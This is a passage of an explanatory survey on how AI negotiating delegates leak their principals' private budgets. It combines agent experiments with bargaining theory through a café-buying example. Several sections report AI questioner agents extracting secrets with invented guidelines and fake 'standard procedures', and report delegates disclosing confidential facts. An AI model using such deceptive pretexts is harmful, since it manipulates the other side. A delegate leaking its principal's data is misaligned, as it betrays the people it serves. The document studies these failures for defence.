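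Larger models were also more successful questioners. Das and colleagues tested the goal-listing version with three models against the same delegate. It obtained the family history in 55% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter model, 65% with 32 billion and 90% with 70 billion. A counterpart can therefore improve its chances by using a larger model, even if the principal's delegate stays the same.

In one conversation, the questioner cited supposed new guidelines under which insurers sometimes require hereditary markers, and asked whether the file contained any. The delegate replied that the file mentioned an early fatal heart attack on the mother's side. The pretext made the forbidden fact look like information the paperwork required.

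Das and colleagues also tested whether the questioner could infer a secret that the delegate never stated, in this case a patient's mental health condition. In one conversation, the delegate mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner inferred depression. The two versions of the questioner reached the correct condition with high confidence for 70% and 60% of patients. But they sometimes mistook general talk about depression for a clue, and the goal-listing version guessed wrongly for every patient who had no condition. A dealer that treats every remark as a hint about the budget could make the same mistake.

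The audit provides little evidence about the agencies' individual techniques. A language model sorted the successful conversations by strategy and labeled most of them as pointed, systematic questioning, followed by general questions and direct requests, with some hypotheticals and appeals to authority. Its categories did not include bracketing, false statements or flattery, so the audit doesn't show how often the questioner used them or whether they helped.

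### When the other agents ask questions

The agents in *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025) were supposed to work together, whereas the delegates in that audit faced an opponent built to extract secrets. *MAGPIE* has 158 tasks for groups of two to four agents, such as negotiating a salary or dividing computer chips between research teams. Each agent had private facts, a penalty for revealing them and a reward for a good outcome. The agents talked in a group chat for up to ten rounds.

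Agents in the passive condition shared public information and did not ask about each other's data, while those in the active condition questioned each other. Juneja and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which they told the model the penalty for leaking a fact and asked for that fact once.

| Model | One direct request | Passive conversation | Active conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 16.0% | 59.9% |
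| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6% | 27.4% | 50.5% |
| Mistral Large | 31.4% | 22.7% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.5% | 28.8% | 60.0% |

Leakage rose from 16–29% to 50–60%, but questions may not explain the whole increase. In the passive condition, agents could still ask questions and were told not to ignore other people's. In the active condition, they were warned that the others would not give up their figures directly, and were offered five extra points for extracting them. The conditions therefore differed more in how motivated the agents were to extract figures than in whether they could ask questions.

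GPT-4o almost always refused the direct request but leaked in most of the active conversations. Llama complied with the direct request far more often than it leaked in either kind of conversation. The set-ups differ in several ways, but a principal who tested the two models by asking them for the budget would have ranked them very differently from a principal who let them negotiate.

An example about computer chips is similar to the café's problem. The agent that allocated the chips made a routine enquiry, without any trick, and a team leader's agent disclosed that the team could manage with fewer if people worked overtime. In saying so, it nearly stated its reservation price.

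Juneja and colleagues counted a leak only when the exact private value appeared in the chat, so they treat their figures as a lower bound. The count would miss an agent that said its budget was "toward the top" of a range. Agents also reached agreement less often in tasks with little leakage, at 10.8% where leakage was 10% or less, compared with 51% overall. This may be partly because agents that talk more both leak more and settle more.

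### Newer models and plausible reasons

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested seven more models, most of them from 2025. An assistant planned a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with a service provider's agent. The agent helped with the task but also tried to obtain private facts, giving a plausible reason for each request. Among the four models tested in all three domains, the requests succeeded in 37.9% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 84.7% with GPT-5. GPT-5 also completed more of the planning than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

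This test differed from the earlier two, so the percentages don't show whether models have improved. In particular, the main runs did not include the extra privacy instructions that Gomaa and colleagues tried separately. On travel planning, those instructions reduced the share of requests that got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reveal the fact from 67% to 44%, a substantial gain for a change of wording.

Facts that were useful for the task were the hardest to protect. With Claude Sonnet 4 in the house and insurance scenarios, requests for such facts succeeded in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 58% to 72% for facts unrelated to the task. In a purchase, the buyer's budget is a task-relevant fact. The assistant often needed to share something but gave too much detail. When one provider's agent asked about outdoor gear for a safety check, the assistant listed dates, prices and shops, although it could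 have said only that the traveller had her own equipment.

Gomaa and colleagues also read seven conversations closely. The provider's agent built trust with good recommendations and then, usually in the second or third turn, cited a standard procedure that required some private detail. In the privacy cases, the assistant never asked for evidence that the procedure existed. One defence the FBI suggests is to reply, "Why do you ask?" A delegate could do the same, but an agent that invents a procedure can also invent a reason for it, so the delegate would still need a way to check the answer.

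The evidence on AI delegates therefore covers only adaptive questioning and requests with plausible reasons. Gomaa and colleagues say that they did not try to attribute success to particular tactics, and neither of the other experiments isolated one. The case that bracketing, deliberate mistakes, give-and-take and flattery work on delegates rests on human habits and on what developers train models to do. Researchers could test these techniques directly and fairly cheaply by giving the same delegate the same budget many times, changing only the technique, and measuring how far each conversation narrowed the dealer's estimate. They would have to measure the estimate because a delegate's answer to a bracket can narrow it without ever stating the figure $8,400.

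## What bargaining reveals even when no question is answered

A delegate that recognises all of these techniques and answers none of the dealer's questions still has to make offers and accept or refuse the dealer's. These choices depend on the limit it wants to hide. Economists have worked out how much a rational counterpart can learn from them, usually by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In equilibrium, each side knows the other's strategy but not its private facts, so it can work backwards from an offer to the limit behind it.

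### Reading a limit from a sealed bid

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple form of bargaining in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices, and otherwise there is no deal. In equilibrium, each side's offer rises with its own reservation price.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives bidding formulas for the case where the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller with cost *c* asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4. Anyone who sees the buyer's bid can recover the value by subtracting 1/12 and multiplying by 3/2, so a bid of 0.65 reveals a value of 0.85.

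The buyer bids below its value *v* because raising its bid *b* adds half of the increase to the price of every deal it would have won anyway. A slightly higher bid also wins a few more deals, each worth *v* − *b* to the buyer. The seller's possible asks start at 1/4 and are all equally likely, so the two effects balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2. Solving for *b* gives the bidding formula. For a value of 0.85 and a bid of 0.65, both sides equal 0.20.

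In the café example, 0 stands for $5,000 and 1 for $10,000, and we suppose the café is as uncertain about the dealer's cost as the dealer is about the café's limit. With a limit of $8,400, the café bids about $7,683. The dealer, with a cost of $6,000, asks about $6,917, and the machine sells for $7,300. Because the dealer knows its own ask and the price is halfway between the ask and the bid, it can work out the café's bid without seeing it, and from the bid the exact limit of $8,400.

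This calculation works only if both sides follow the linear formulas, and the same game has many other equilibria. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families, one of which uses bids that move in steps. In the simplest step equilibrium, both sides treat $7,500 as the only possible price. The buyer bids that price if its limit is higher, and the seller asks for it if its cost is lower. The café's bid then reveals one bit, which is whether its limit is above $7,500. On average, this fixed price captures 75% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 84% for the linear formulas, so the two sides miss some deals in exchange for the extra secrecy.

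Human bids seem to fit the linear formulas better. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which people's bids were qualitatively consistent with them. A language model may follow some other rule, which the dealer would have to learn from the model's past offers.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Under the linear formulas, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least a quarter of the range, or $1,250 here. If the dealer had spent $7,600 on the machine, the dealer and the café would have $800 to share but would still fail to agree. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no change to the rules of bargaining can eliminate such failures.

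Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible object. Each side knows its own value and treats the other's as an independent random draw from an interval in which every value has positive probability density, and the two intervals overlap. Both sides are risk-neutral, and their utility from money adds to their utility from the object. Taking part is voluntary, so each side must expect at least to break even once it knows its own value. The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no outside subsidy. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

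The theorem covers every procedure, from sealed bids to a long chat between two AI agents, because of an argument called the *revelation principle*. For any procedure, a mediator could ask both sides for their values in confidence and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which equilibrium rules out. The proof therefore only has to consider mediators that give both sides a reason to be honest.

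With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by an average of 1/3 across all worthwhile deals. But in any voluntary, unsubsidised procedure, the average gap in completed deals must be at least 1/2, so some deals with smaller gaps have to fail. Making every worthwhile deal happen would take an outside subsidy of 1/6 of the range, about $833 per negotiation on the café's scale. The linear equilibrium does as well on average as any procedure can without a subsidy. It still loses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable and account for only 16% of the possible gains.

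The theorem shows that private values prevent some efficient trades, because each side has a reason to misstate its own value. It does not show that secrets must leak. Even a mediator that never repeated what it was told could not prevent this loss, since the café would still want to understate its limit. The mediator may also reveal that limit through the price it sets. If it reproduces the linear equilibrium, the dealer can calculate the café's limit from the price. If buyers with higher limits get a deal more often, the deal itself is also evidence of a higher limit.

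Fully efficient trade is impossible only under certain conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is then fully efficient. It also reveals both sides' values, since, for example, only a buyer with a value of 3 would accept. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption about utility from money and found that efficient trade can be possible. They explain in a later version that enough risk aversion, or a strong enough effect of wealth on what people will pay, can remove the impossibility. Trade also approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

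A broker that wants a profit makes the problem worse. In the uniform example, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that such a broker arranges a sale only if the gap is at least half the range, or $2,500. It would not arrange one between the café and the dealer, whose gap is $2,400.

### Refusals as evidence

Most negotiations involve more than one offer, and the seller learns something from each refusal about who is still bargaining. A seller can start high, sell to the buyers with the highest limits and then lower the price for the rest, which economists call *screening*. *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1983) analyses a two-person, two-period bargaining game.

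In a similar game for the café, the dealer can make two offers, and the delegate can only accept or refuse each one. The dealer's cost is $6,000, and it thinks the café's limit is equally likely to be anything from $5,000 to $10,000. A deal in the second round is worth 80% as much to each side as the same deal in the first.

In the last round, if every buyer with a limit above some cutoff *k* has already bought, the dealer's best price is halfway between its cost and *k*. A buyer with a limit of exactly *k* must be indifferent between buying in the first round and waiting for that price, so *k* − *p*₁ = 0.8(*k* − *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the opening and final prices. Therefore *p*₁ = 6,000 + 0.6(*k* − 6,000). If *x* = *k* − 6,000, the dealer's expected profit is proportional to 0.6*x*(4,000 − *x*) + 0.2*x*², which is largest at *x* = 3,000. This gives a cutoff of $9,000, an opening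 price of $7,800 and a final price of $7,500.

The café can afford $7,800 but should refuse it. Accepting would gain it $600, while waiting for $7,500 is worth 80% of $900, or $720. The refusal therefore shows only that the limit is below $9,000. A dealer that took it at face value would wrongly conclude that the limit is below $7,800. When the café accepts $7,500, the dealer learns that the limit is between $7,500 and $9,000, which amounts to 1.7 bits in total. The delegate cannot avoid revealing that much in this equilibrium.

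A careless delegate reveals more. The table below shows the dealer's best final offer if the delegate unexpectedly adds a truthful remark to its refusal of $7,800.

| Reply to $7,800 | What the dealer can infer about the limit | Best final offer |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | Below $9,000 | $7,500 |
| "We could pay that, but we want a better price." | $7,800 to $9,000 | $7,800 |
| "No, we have between eight and nine thousand." | $8,000 to $9,000 | $8,000 |
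| "No, our limit is $8,400." | $8,400 | Just under $8,400 |

The delegate had no strategic need to add any of these remarks. The vaguest one costs the café $300, and stating the limit costs it almost $900.

A dealer that learns only from refusals also loses profit by being able to lower its price later. If it could commit to a single price, it would choose $8,000 and expect a profit of $800. With two offers it expects only $720, because buyers know a lower price is coming and wait for it. Ronald Coase described this problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. The *Coase conjecture* is that the more quickly a seller can make new offers, the closer its opening price falls to the lowest limit among the buyers it could profitably serve. For the café's dealer, that is close to cost. Later proofs require buyers to use fairly simple acceptance rules, and other equilibria can keep prices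 higher. But a dealer that already knows the café's exact limit has no reason to lower its price to attract anyone else, so it can hold out for nearly the whole $8,400.

### Delay as a signal

In the two-round game, the dealer controls the timing. Admati and Perry's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987) instead lets a party choose how long to wait before making a counteroffer, and the other side cannot make a new offer in the meantime. A buyer with a low limit can use a long wait to show that its limit is low, because it loses less by waiting than a buyer with more to gain would.

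Suppose the café's limit could be $9,000 or $7,000. The dealer's cost is known to be $6,000, and once the dealer has identified the limit, the two sides split the surplus evenly, at a price of $7,500 or $6,500. A buyer with the high limit gains $1,500 by answering at once. It would gain $2,500 by passing as a buyer with the low limit, so pretending is unprofitable only if the delay reduces a buyer's gain by at least 40%. A buyer with the low limit will still accept that delay, because it keeps $300 of its $500 gain, whereas a quick answer would lead to a price of $7,500, which is above its limit.

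Waiting is a credible sign of a low limit because the buyer loses something by waiting. A café that opens in 12 days may be unable to wait long enough even if its limit is low, and the dealer may then mistake it for a richer buyer. A delegate that replies to everyone within seconds reveals little by its speed, provided the dealer knows it always does this.

In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Cramton (1984) derived an equilibrium in which information comes out gradually, and faster when delay is more costly. High delay costs usually weaken a bargainer in this model, but not for every distribution of the possible gains. Cramton notes that Fudenberg and Tirole found that, in their two-period game, a party can sometimes benefit from a higher delay cost.

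### The ratchet effect

When the café accepts $7,500, it reveals information that can affect the next sale, though not the one just completed. A party that expects to meet the same counterpart again therefore has a reason to reject offers it would otherwise accept. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, because once a seller learns what a buyer can pay and the price rises, it is unlikely to come back down.

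Suppose the café also needs a yearly service contract, which is equally likely to be worth $900 or $600 a year to it. The dealer sets a new price each year for two years, and servicing the machine costs the dealer nothing. If the dealer asks for $800 in the first year and a café with the higher value accepts, the dealer learns that value and charges $900 in the second year, so the café gains $100 in total. If the café refuses, the dealer charges $600 in the second year and the café gains $300. For the same reason, a café with the higher value does better to refuse any first-year price above $600. The dealer therefore does best to charge $600, which either kind of café accepts, so the dealer learns nothing from the sale.

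In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), Hart and Tirole found that in long relationships governed by short-term contracts, a seller facing patient buyers keeps the price low until near the end, because buyers who value the service highly won't reveal themselves earlier. A delegate that casually mentions how much the service is worth gives up this protection for every year that follows, especially if the counterpart is an AI agent with a lasting memory.

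*Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) describes a similar complaint that advertisers made in a 2022 lawsuit. They alleged that Google encouraged them to bid their true values in its advertising auctions, stored the losing bids, and later used those bids against them to set individual minimum prices.

### Cheap talk and unravelling

Offers and delays are credible partly because they have consequences. Farrell and Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining* (1989) that some ordinary talk can be believable too, even though it binds nobody and has no direct consequences. In their model, the buyer and the seller each announce how keen they are before submitting sealed bids. A party that says it is keen makes serious bargaining more likely but gets a worse price.

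For example, suppose the dealer serves every buyer that sounds keen and charges it $8,000, but serves only half of those that sound cool and charges them $7,000. A buyer with limit *v* prefers to sound keen if *v* − 8,000 is greater than half of *v* − 7,000, which is true only when *v* is above $9,000. The café's limit is $8,400, so it should sound cool, which gains it $700 on average, compared with $400 for sounding keen. If the dealer served only a quarter of the buyers that sound cool, the average gain from sounding cool would fall to $350, and the café should sound keen. In both cases, a believable announcement shows only whether the limit is above or below some cutoff, and no equilibrium of this kind requires the delegate to give a figure.

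Talk reveals far more when a party can prove what it says. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate papers from 1981, considered sellers that can prove the quality of their goods but cannot fake the proof. Sellers with the best goods prove their quality. Buyers then think less of those that stay silent, so the next-best sellers do the same, and so on until buyers take silence to mean the worst quality. Economists call this *unravelling*.

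A buyer with a high budget limit has a reason to hide it. Suppose the limit is $6,000, $7,000, $8,000, $9,000 or $10,000, all equally likely, and each buyer holds a signed approval form showing the figure. The dealer asks to see the form and charges more when it thinks the limit is higher. If nobody showed the form, the dealer would estimate $8,000, so buyers with limits of $6,000 and $7,000 would show theirs. The average among the rest would then be $9,000, so the $8,000 buyer would have a reason to show its form too. That would raise the average to $9,500, the $9,000 buyer would follow, and the dealer could assume that any buyer who still hadn't shown a form had a limit of $10,000.

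Unravelling needs several conditions, and a real negotiation often lacks at least one:

- The claim must be provable. Any delegate can type "our limit is $7,000," so a dealer need not think worse of one that doesn't.
- Proof must cost little. If showing the form also exposed the café's suppliers or finances, even a buyer with a low limit might keep it private.
- The dealer must be sure that the buyer has the proof. If only half of the buyers in the example hold a form, those with limits of $9,000 and $10,000 can hide among the buyers that have nothing to show. The dealer's estimate for a silent buyer then settles at about $8,430.
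- The dealer must draw the inference. One that treats silence as ordinary manners puts no pressure on anyone.
- The buyer must be free to choose. If the dealer knows that a delegate's rules forbid it to discuss any budget, high or low, its silence carries no information.

A principal can arrange the last of these directly by giving the delegate a fixed rule that does not depend on the figure. Designers of query systems face a similar problem when they decide which questions to refuse. A platform that let delegates show certified copies of their instructions would have the opposite effect to a fixed rule, because the copies would provide the proof required for unravelling.

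### Protocols that reveal less

When several buyers compete, the choice of auction affects how much each must reveal. Suppose three cafés with limits of $7,200, $7,900 and $8,400 want the same machine. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each café does best to bid its true limit, so the dealer sees all three figures. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one buyer remains. The same café wins at the same price, $7,900, but the dealer learns only that the winner's limit is at least that much.

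Milgrom and Segal (2020) call this property *unconditional winner privacy*. They suggest, in a passage quoted in Gao and Tang's *Private From Whom?* (2025), that it may ease winners' fears of misuse and encourage people to take part. It can also protect the auctioneer. Haupt and Hitzig describe a second-price auction of radio spectrum in New Zealand that exposed the government to criticism by revealing how much more the winner would have paid.

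Haupt and Hitzig define a more general standard. An auction produces a *contextual privacy violation* if the auctioneer can distinguish between two possible values of a bidder even though both would have led to the same outcome, given everyone else's values. A descending auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it and the winner pays that price, produces none. The auctioneer needed every earlier "no" to determine the outcome, since a "yes" would have ended the auction at a higher price.

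A second-price auction with three or more bidders can't always avoid violations if the auctioneer questions bidders one at a time. Suppose two losing cafés each have a limit of $7,900. If only one limit had been lower, the price would have stayed the same, but if both had been lower, it would have fallen. So the auctioneer has to ask one of the cafés a question whose answer turns out not to matter. Haupt and Hitzig found the same problem in efficient markets with at least four traders that set one price for several buyers and sellers.

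The designer can still choose whom to protect by questioning those bidders as late as possible. In Haupt and Hitzig's *ascending-join* auction, two bidders start, and another joins at the current price whenever one drops out. If the cafés with limits of $7,900 and $8,400 start, the third café joins at $7,900 and immediately drops out. The dealer learns that the third café's limit is below $7,900 but not that it is $7,200.

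Protecting bidders from the auctioneer can expose them to each other. Gao and Tang compare two auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. In the sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer sees every bid, but the losers learn only that they lost. In the descending auction, the auctioneer never sees the losing bids, but every loser learns the winning price. Gao and Tang prove that this trade-off holds widely when bidders communicate directly with an auctioneer, without cryptography or an outside mediator. Even so, the ascending auction reveals less to the auctioneer than the sealed second-price auction does, and no more to the bidders. In *Privacy Preserving Auctions*, Eilat, Eliaz and Mu instead measure how many bits the published price reveals to an outside observer about how much the winner was willing to pay.

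Under the strictest standard of privacy, bidders find the outcome by exchanging messages among themselves, without a trusted auctioneer, and reveal nothing else, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Brandt and Sandholm's *(Im)Possibility of Unconditionally Privacy-Preserving Auctions* shows that this is possible for the auction in which the winner pays its own bid. The bidders go down the list of prices together, and each announces at every step whether it would pay. This is slow, taking up to 63 rounds with 64 possible bids, but no private method is faster. The paper also shows that the standard is impossible to meet for the second-price auction with more than two bidders. *On the existence of unconditionally privacy-preserving auction protocols* (Brandt and Sandholm, 2008) adds that this auction remains impossible to run privately even if the bidders may reveal all but one of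 the losing bids.

Their proof uses a result called the *Corners Lemma*, which also applies to the café and the dealer. Suppose the two want to find out only whether a deal is possible:

| | Dealer's cost is $7,000 | Dealer's cost is $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Café's limit is $7,500 | Yes | No |
| Café's limit is $8,500 | Yes | Yes |

By the lemma, two parties cannot privately compute a result that is the same at three corners of such a square and different at the fourth. If the café reveals its limit first and the dealer's cost is $7,000, the dealer has learned a limit it did not need to know. If the dealer reveals its cost first and the café's limit is $8,500, the café has learned a cost it did not need to know. So even checking whether a bargaining zone exists reveals more than the answer, unless the parties have outside help.

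A trusted mediator can do the check, and so can cryptography if certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as experts believe. Both sides then learn only "yes" or "no". But they must also limit how often they run the check, because a dealer that can repeat it with a different invented cost each time can carry out the same six-step binary search as before, even if the delegate answers no questions.

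## Inferring a budget from offers and shopping behaviour

A dealer can infer a buyer's limit from its offers even if the two sides are not in equilibrium. It only has to recognise the rule that produces the offers. This may be easier with AI delegates than with human buyers, because one company can run thousands of copies of the same agent, and a dealer that has sold to a few hundred of them can learn how they concede.

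### A limit inside a concession schedule

A simple automated buyer raises its offers on a fixed schedule, such as

o(t) = a + (L − a)(t/T)^k

Here o(t) is the offer in round *t*, *a* is the starting point, *L* is the buyer's limit and *T* is the last round. If the exponent *k* is 1, the offer rises in equal steps, and if *k* is higher, it rises slowly at first and faster later. In the last round, t/T equals 1, so the buyer offers its full limit.

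Suppose the café's delegate starts from $6,000 and has ten rounds, with *k* = 1. In round 3 it offers $6,720. A dealer that knows the schedule can tell that this offer is three tenths of the way from $6,000 to the delegate's limit. It divides the $720 increase by 0.3, gets $2,400, and concludes that the limit is $8,400. The delegate has revealed its limit without answering any questions, while its offer is still $1,680 below that limit.

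If the dealer doesn't know *k*, one more offer is enough to work it out. With *k* = 2, the delegate would offer $6,216 in round 3 and $6,864 in round 6, which are $216 and $864 above $6,000. The increase quadrupled when the time doubled, so *k* must be 2, and dividing $216 by 0.3² again gives $2,400.

The number of rounds is harder to find. A buyer that adds $240 a round has a limit of $7,200 if its schedule ends after five rounds, $8,400 if it ends after ten and $8,880 if it ends after twelve. All three buyers make the same offers for the first five rounds. A dealer that learns how long the café's delegate can keep bargaining can therefore work out the café's budget.

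Some patterns of offers reveal an agent's limit even without a deadline. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) describes an agent that buys health insurance with a budget of $3,000. A cryptographic proof stops the insurer from reading the budget, but the agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase, $100, is 40% of the first, $250. If every later increase is also 40% of the one before, the remaining increases add up to about $67, and the insurer can estimate the limit at about $3,017.

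Language models have bargaining habits, even though they don't usually follow a written formula. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each bargained over a price in 1,800 negotiations with the same simulated counterpart. Some models opened with an extreme price and held to it, some opened the same way and then gave ground, and others settled near the middle or accepted quickly. Each model kept its style across six kinds of counterpart. The study did not test whether anyone could infer a model's limit from its style, but a dealer that recognised the model could at least guess the shape of its concession schedule.

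### Adding noise to the offers

Rani measured how well an observer can read such a schedule, and whether random changes to the offers prevent it. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, buyers followed the formula above, with limits spread evenly from $2,000 to $8,000. Three statistical models, two built from decision trees and one neural network, learned to estimate the limit from records of past negotiations. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 5% of the scale, or about $300. The three models were correct 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average limit.

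The defence adds random noise to each offer, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The noise has a standard deviation of σ_max(1 − t/T)^β in round *t*, where σ_max is the peak level of noise and β controls how fast it fades. Early offers therefore vary widely, while later ones stay closer to the schedule so that the two sides can still agree. If the noise pushes an offer above the buyer's limit, the defence then lowers it to the limit.

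With this defence, the three models were correct 33% to 40% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the models still did three to four times better than guessing the average. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%.

Rani reports that the noise cost nothing in the value of the deals, but the measure used is the final price divided by the buyer's limit. This ratio rose from 0.890 to 0.908, which Rani counts as a small gain. For a buyer, it is a loss. With the café's limit, it would mean paying about $7,627 instead of $7,476. The problem grows with the noise, as a separate set of runs shows:

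| Peak noise (σ_max) | Correct estimates | Price as a share of the limit | The same share of $8,400 | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68.5% | 0.889 | $7,468 | 93.2% |
| 0.10 | 56.5% | 0.900 | $7,560 | 91.2% |
| 0.25 | 41.5% | 0.908 | $7,627 | 91.8% |
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 0.932 | $7,829 | 90.5% |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 0.954 | $8,014 | 90.5% |

At the highest setting, the café would hide its limit from most observers and pay close to it anyway.

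The cap creates another leak. In the last round the schedule reaches the limit, and the noise, which never falls below a small minimum, pushes the offer above it half the time. The cap then lowers those offers to exactly the limit. Under Rani's formulas, about 84% of last-round offers would lie within the 5% tolerance, so an observer who sees one could use it as an estimate of the limit.

Rani acknowledges that the cap can reveal the limit. The paper's privacy theorem excludes this cap and assumes instead that the delegate caps its offers at a public figure no lower than the limit. But with a public cap of, say, $10,000, the same noise would push half of the café's last offers above the $8,400 the owner has authorised. The delegate could prevent this by ending its schedule well below the limit, but it would lose some deals.

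The guarantee is weak at these settings, even with a public cap. It is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much a small change in the secret can alter the probability of what an observer sees. For the last round alone, Rani's formula allows those probabilities to differ by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Rani concedes that the bound may be large and relies on the measured accuracy instead.

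That accuracy depends on which model makes the guess. The three statistical models were trained on offers without noise and then tested on offers with noise. Rani also tested a neural network that adapted to the noise. It was correct 34.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary network. The random forest reached 40.2% without adapting, so the adapted network was not a very strong opponent.

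The negotiations lasted only three rounds, and the observer took no part in them, whereas a real dealer can choose counteroffers that test the limit. No language model bargained in the study either, so the 82% to 83% figure applies only to offers generated by one family of formulas. An agent that improvises its offers might be harder to read, or its habits might reveal the limit just as reliably.

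### What a description of the buyer gives away

A delegate can reveal its budget by how it shops, before it makes any offer. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for wireless headphones in 720 conversations with an AI seller, each lasting up to four turns.

In half of the conversations, the buyer's agent had a written description of its customer but no dollar figure. One customer was a graduate student on a very tight budget, and another was an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on equipment at home. In the other half, the agent had only a maximum budget, with strict instructions to keep it confidential. Both halves covered six amounts from $50 to $500. Alavi and Nozari chose the amount for each description and did not show it to the agents. A separate model then read each conversation, without seeing the seller's catalogue, and estimated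 the most the customer would pay.

| Target | Estimate from a described customer | Same conversations, identity clues removed | Estimate from a confidential budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $222 |

When the agent had a description of the customer but had never seen a budget figure, each extra $100 in the target raised the estimate by about $100 (a slope of 1.00), and the average error was $48. An agent that knew the exact budget and had orders to hide it revealed much less. Each extra $100 then raised the estimate by only $21 (a slope of 0.21), and the average error was $92.

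The agents often introduced themselves as students or consultants, so the estimates might have reflected stereotypes. To check this, Alavi and Nozari had a model delete every mention of jobs, lifestyle, possessions and money worries from the conversations, but keep the questions about products and the reactions to prices. The slope fell only to 0.93. In another test, they removed all financial words from the descriptions before the agents saw them, and the slope was 0.85. The estimate for the $50 student rose to $142 in that test because the agent no longer resisted the more expensive products.

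They call the mechanism *role coherence*. A language model that represents a described person behaves as that person plausibly would. The student's agent worries over a $40 difference between two pairs of headphones, while the audiophile's agent asks about sound formats and does not object to a $399.99 price. A seller can learn from both reactions. An agent given only a number has no character to act out, so it asks much the same general questions whatever the number is.

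The café's owner might not think of a description of their situation as confidential. An instruction such as "I'm opening my first café on borrowed money, so be careful" doesn't state a budget, but it may shape every question the delegate asks about warranties and discounts.

The slope of 1.00 makes the method look more exact than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, played the buyer, the seller and the estimator, so the estimates came from conversations the same model had written. Alavi and Nozari argue, from theories of how language models play roles, that other models should behave similarly, but they did not test any. The targets are also the researchers' own judgements of what such customers would pay. Three descriptions that they had assigned a target of $300 produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480, and real students and audiophiles vary at least as much.

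The store's prices also helped the estimator. The store sold five pairs of headphones for $49.99 to $399.99, and the seller usually quoted some of these prices. When the researchers removed all dollar amounts from the conversations, the estimator still ranked the six customers correctly, but its dollar estimates were on the wrong scale, averaging $1,390 for the audiophile. The rest of the conversation showed how rich a customer seemed, and the quoted prices helped convert that into a dollar figure. A dealer knows its own prices, so the café could not rely on this error to hide its budget.

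Alavi and Nozari's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that instructions to the agent cannot close this channel. Some agents had a description and others had an instruction to hide their customer's means, but none had both, which is the combination a typical principal would use. The test that deleted identity clues afterwards shows only that this one kind of editing fails. The low slope for confidential budgets is also limited evidence, because the seller was told not to ask about budget unless the buyer raised it. In earlier experiments, sellers that pressed for private facts obtained many of them.

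The paper proposes three remedies and tests none of them:

- An intermediary could rewrite the description as a generic request before the agent meets the seller. The seller would learn less, but the student might have to hear about $400 headphones.
- The agent could present a different persona in each session, which would confuse a seller that compares sessions. Within any one session, the persona still suggests a price, and it may lead the agent to the wrong product.
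- A service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. This prevents a seller from building up a file, but a seller that reads the conversation as it happens can raise its price without knowing who the customer is.

### Whether AI sellers use the evidence

The headphone seller had fixed prices and could discount them by at most 10%, so the experiment shows that a reader of the conversation could infer the budget, but not that an AI seller would notice and charge more. Other researchers have tested what AI bargainers do with such evidence.

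Zhang and colleagues simulated a counterpart that usually closed part of the gap between its last price and its limit in each round, with some random variation, so its offers contained evidence about the limit. They asked each language model to report its beliefs about the counterpart during the talks. For every leading model, the combined error in these beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds. Most of that error concerned the counterpart's bargaining stance, such as whether it was aggressive, so the models may still have learned something about the limit. More accurate beliefs didn't reliably bring better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but only a middling share of the surplus.

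Zhang and colleagues then gave the models either the exact posterior probabilities or the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance. They compared the results with those of a program that chose the best moves for that simulation. For Claude Opus 4.7, the exact probabilities closed 1% of the gap between its normal performance and the program's, while the actual facts closed all of it. For Grok 4.20, the probabilities closed 18% and the facts closed nearly all the rest.

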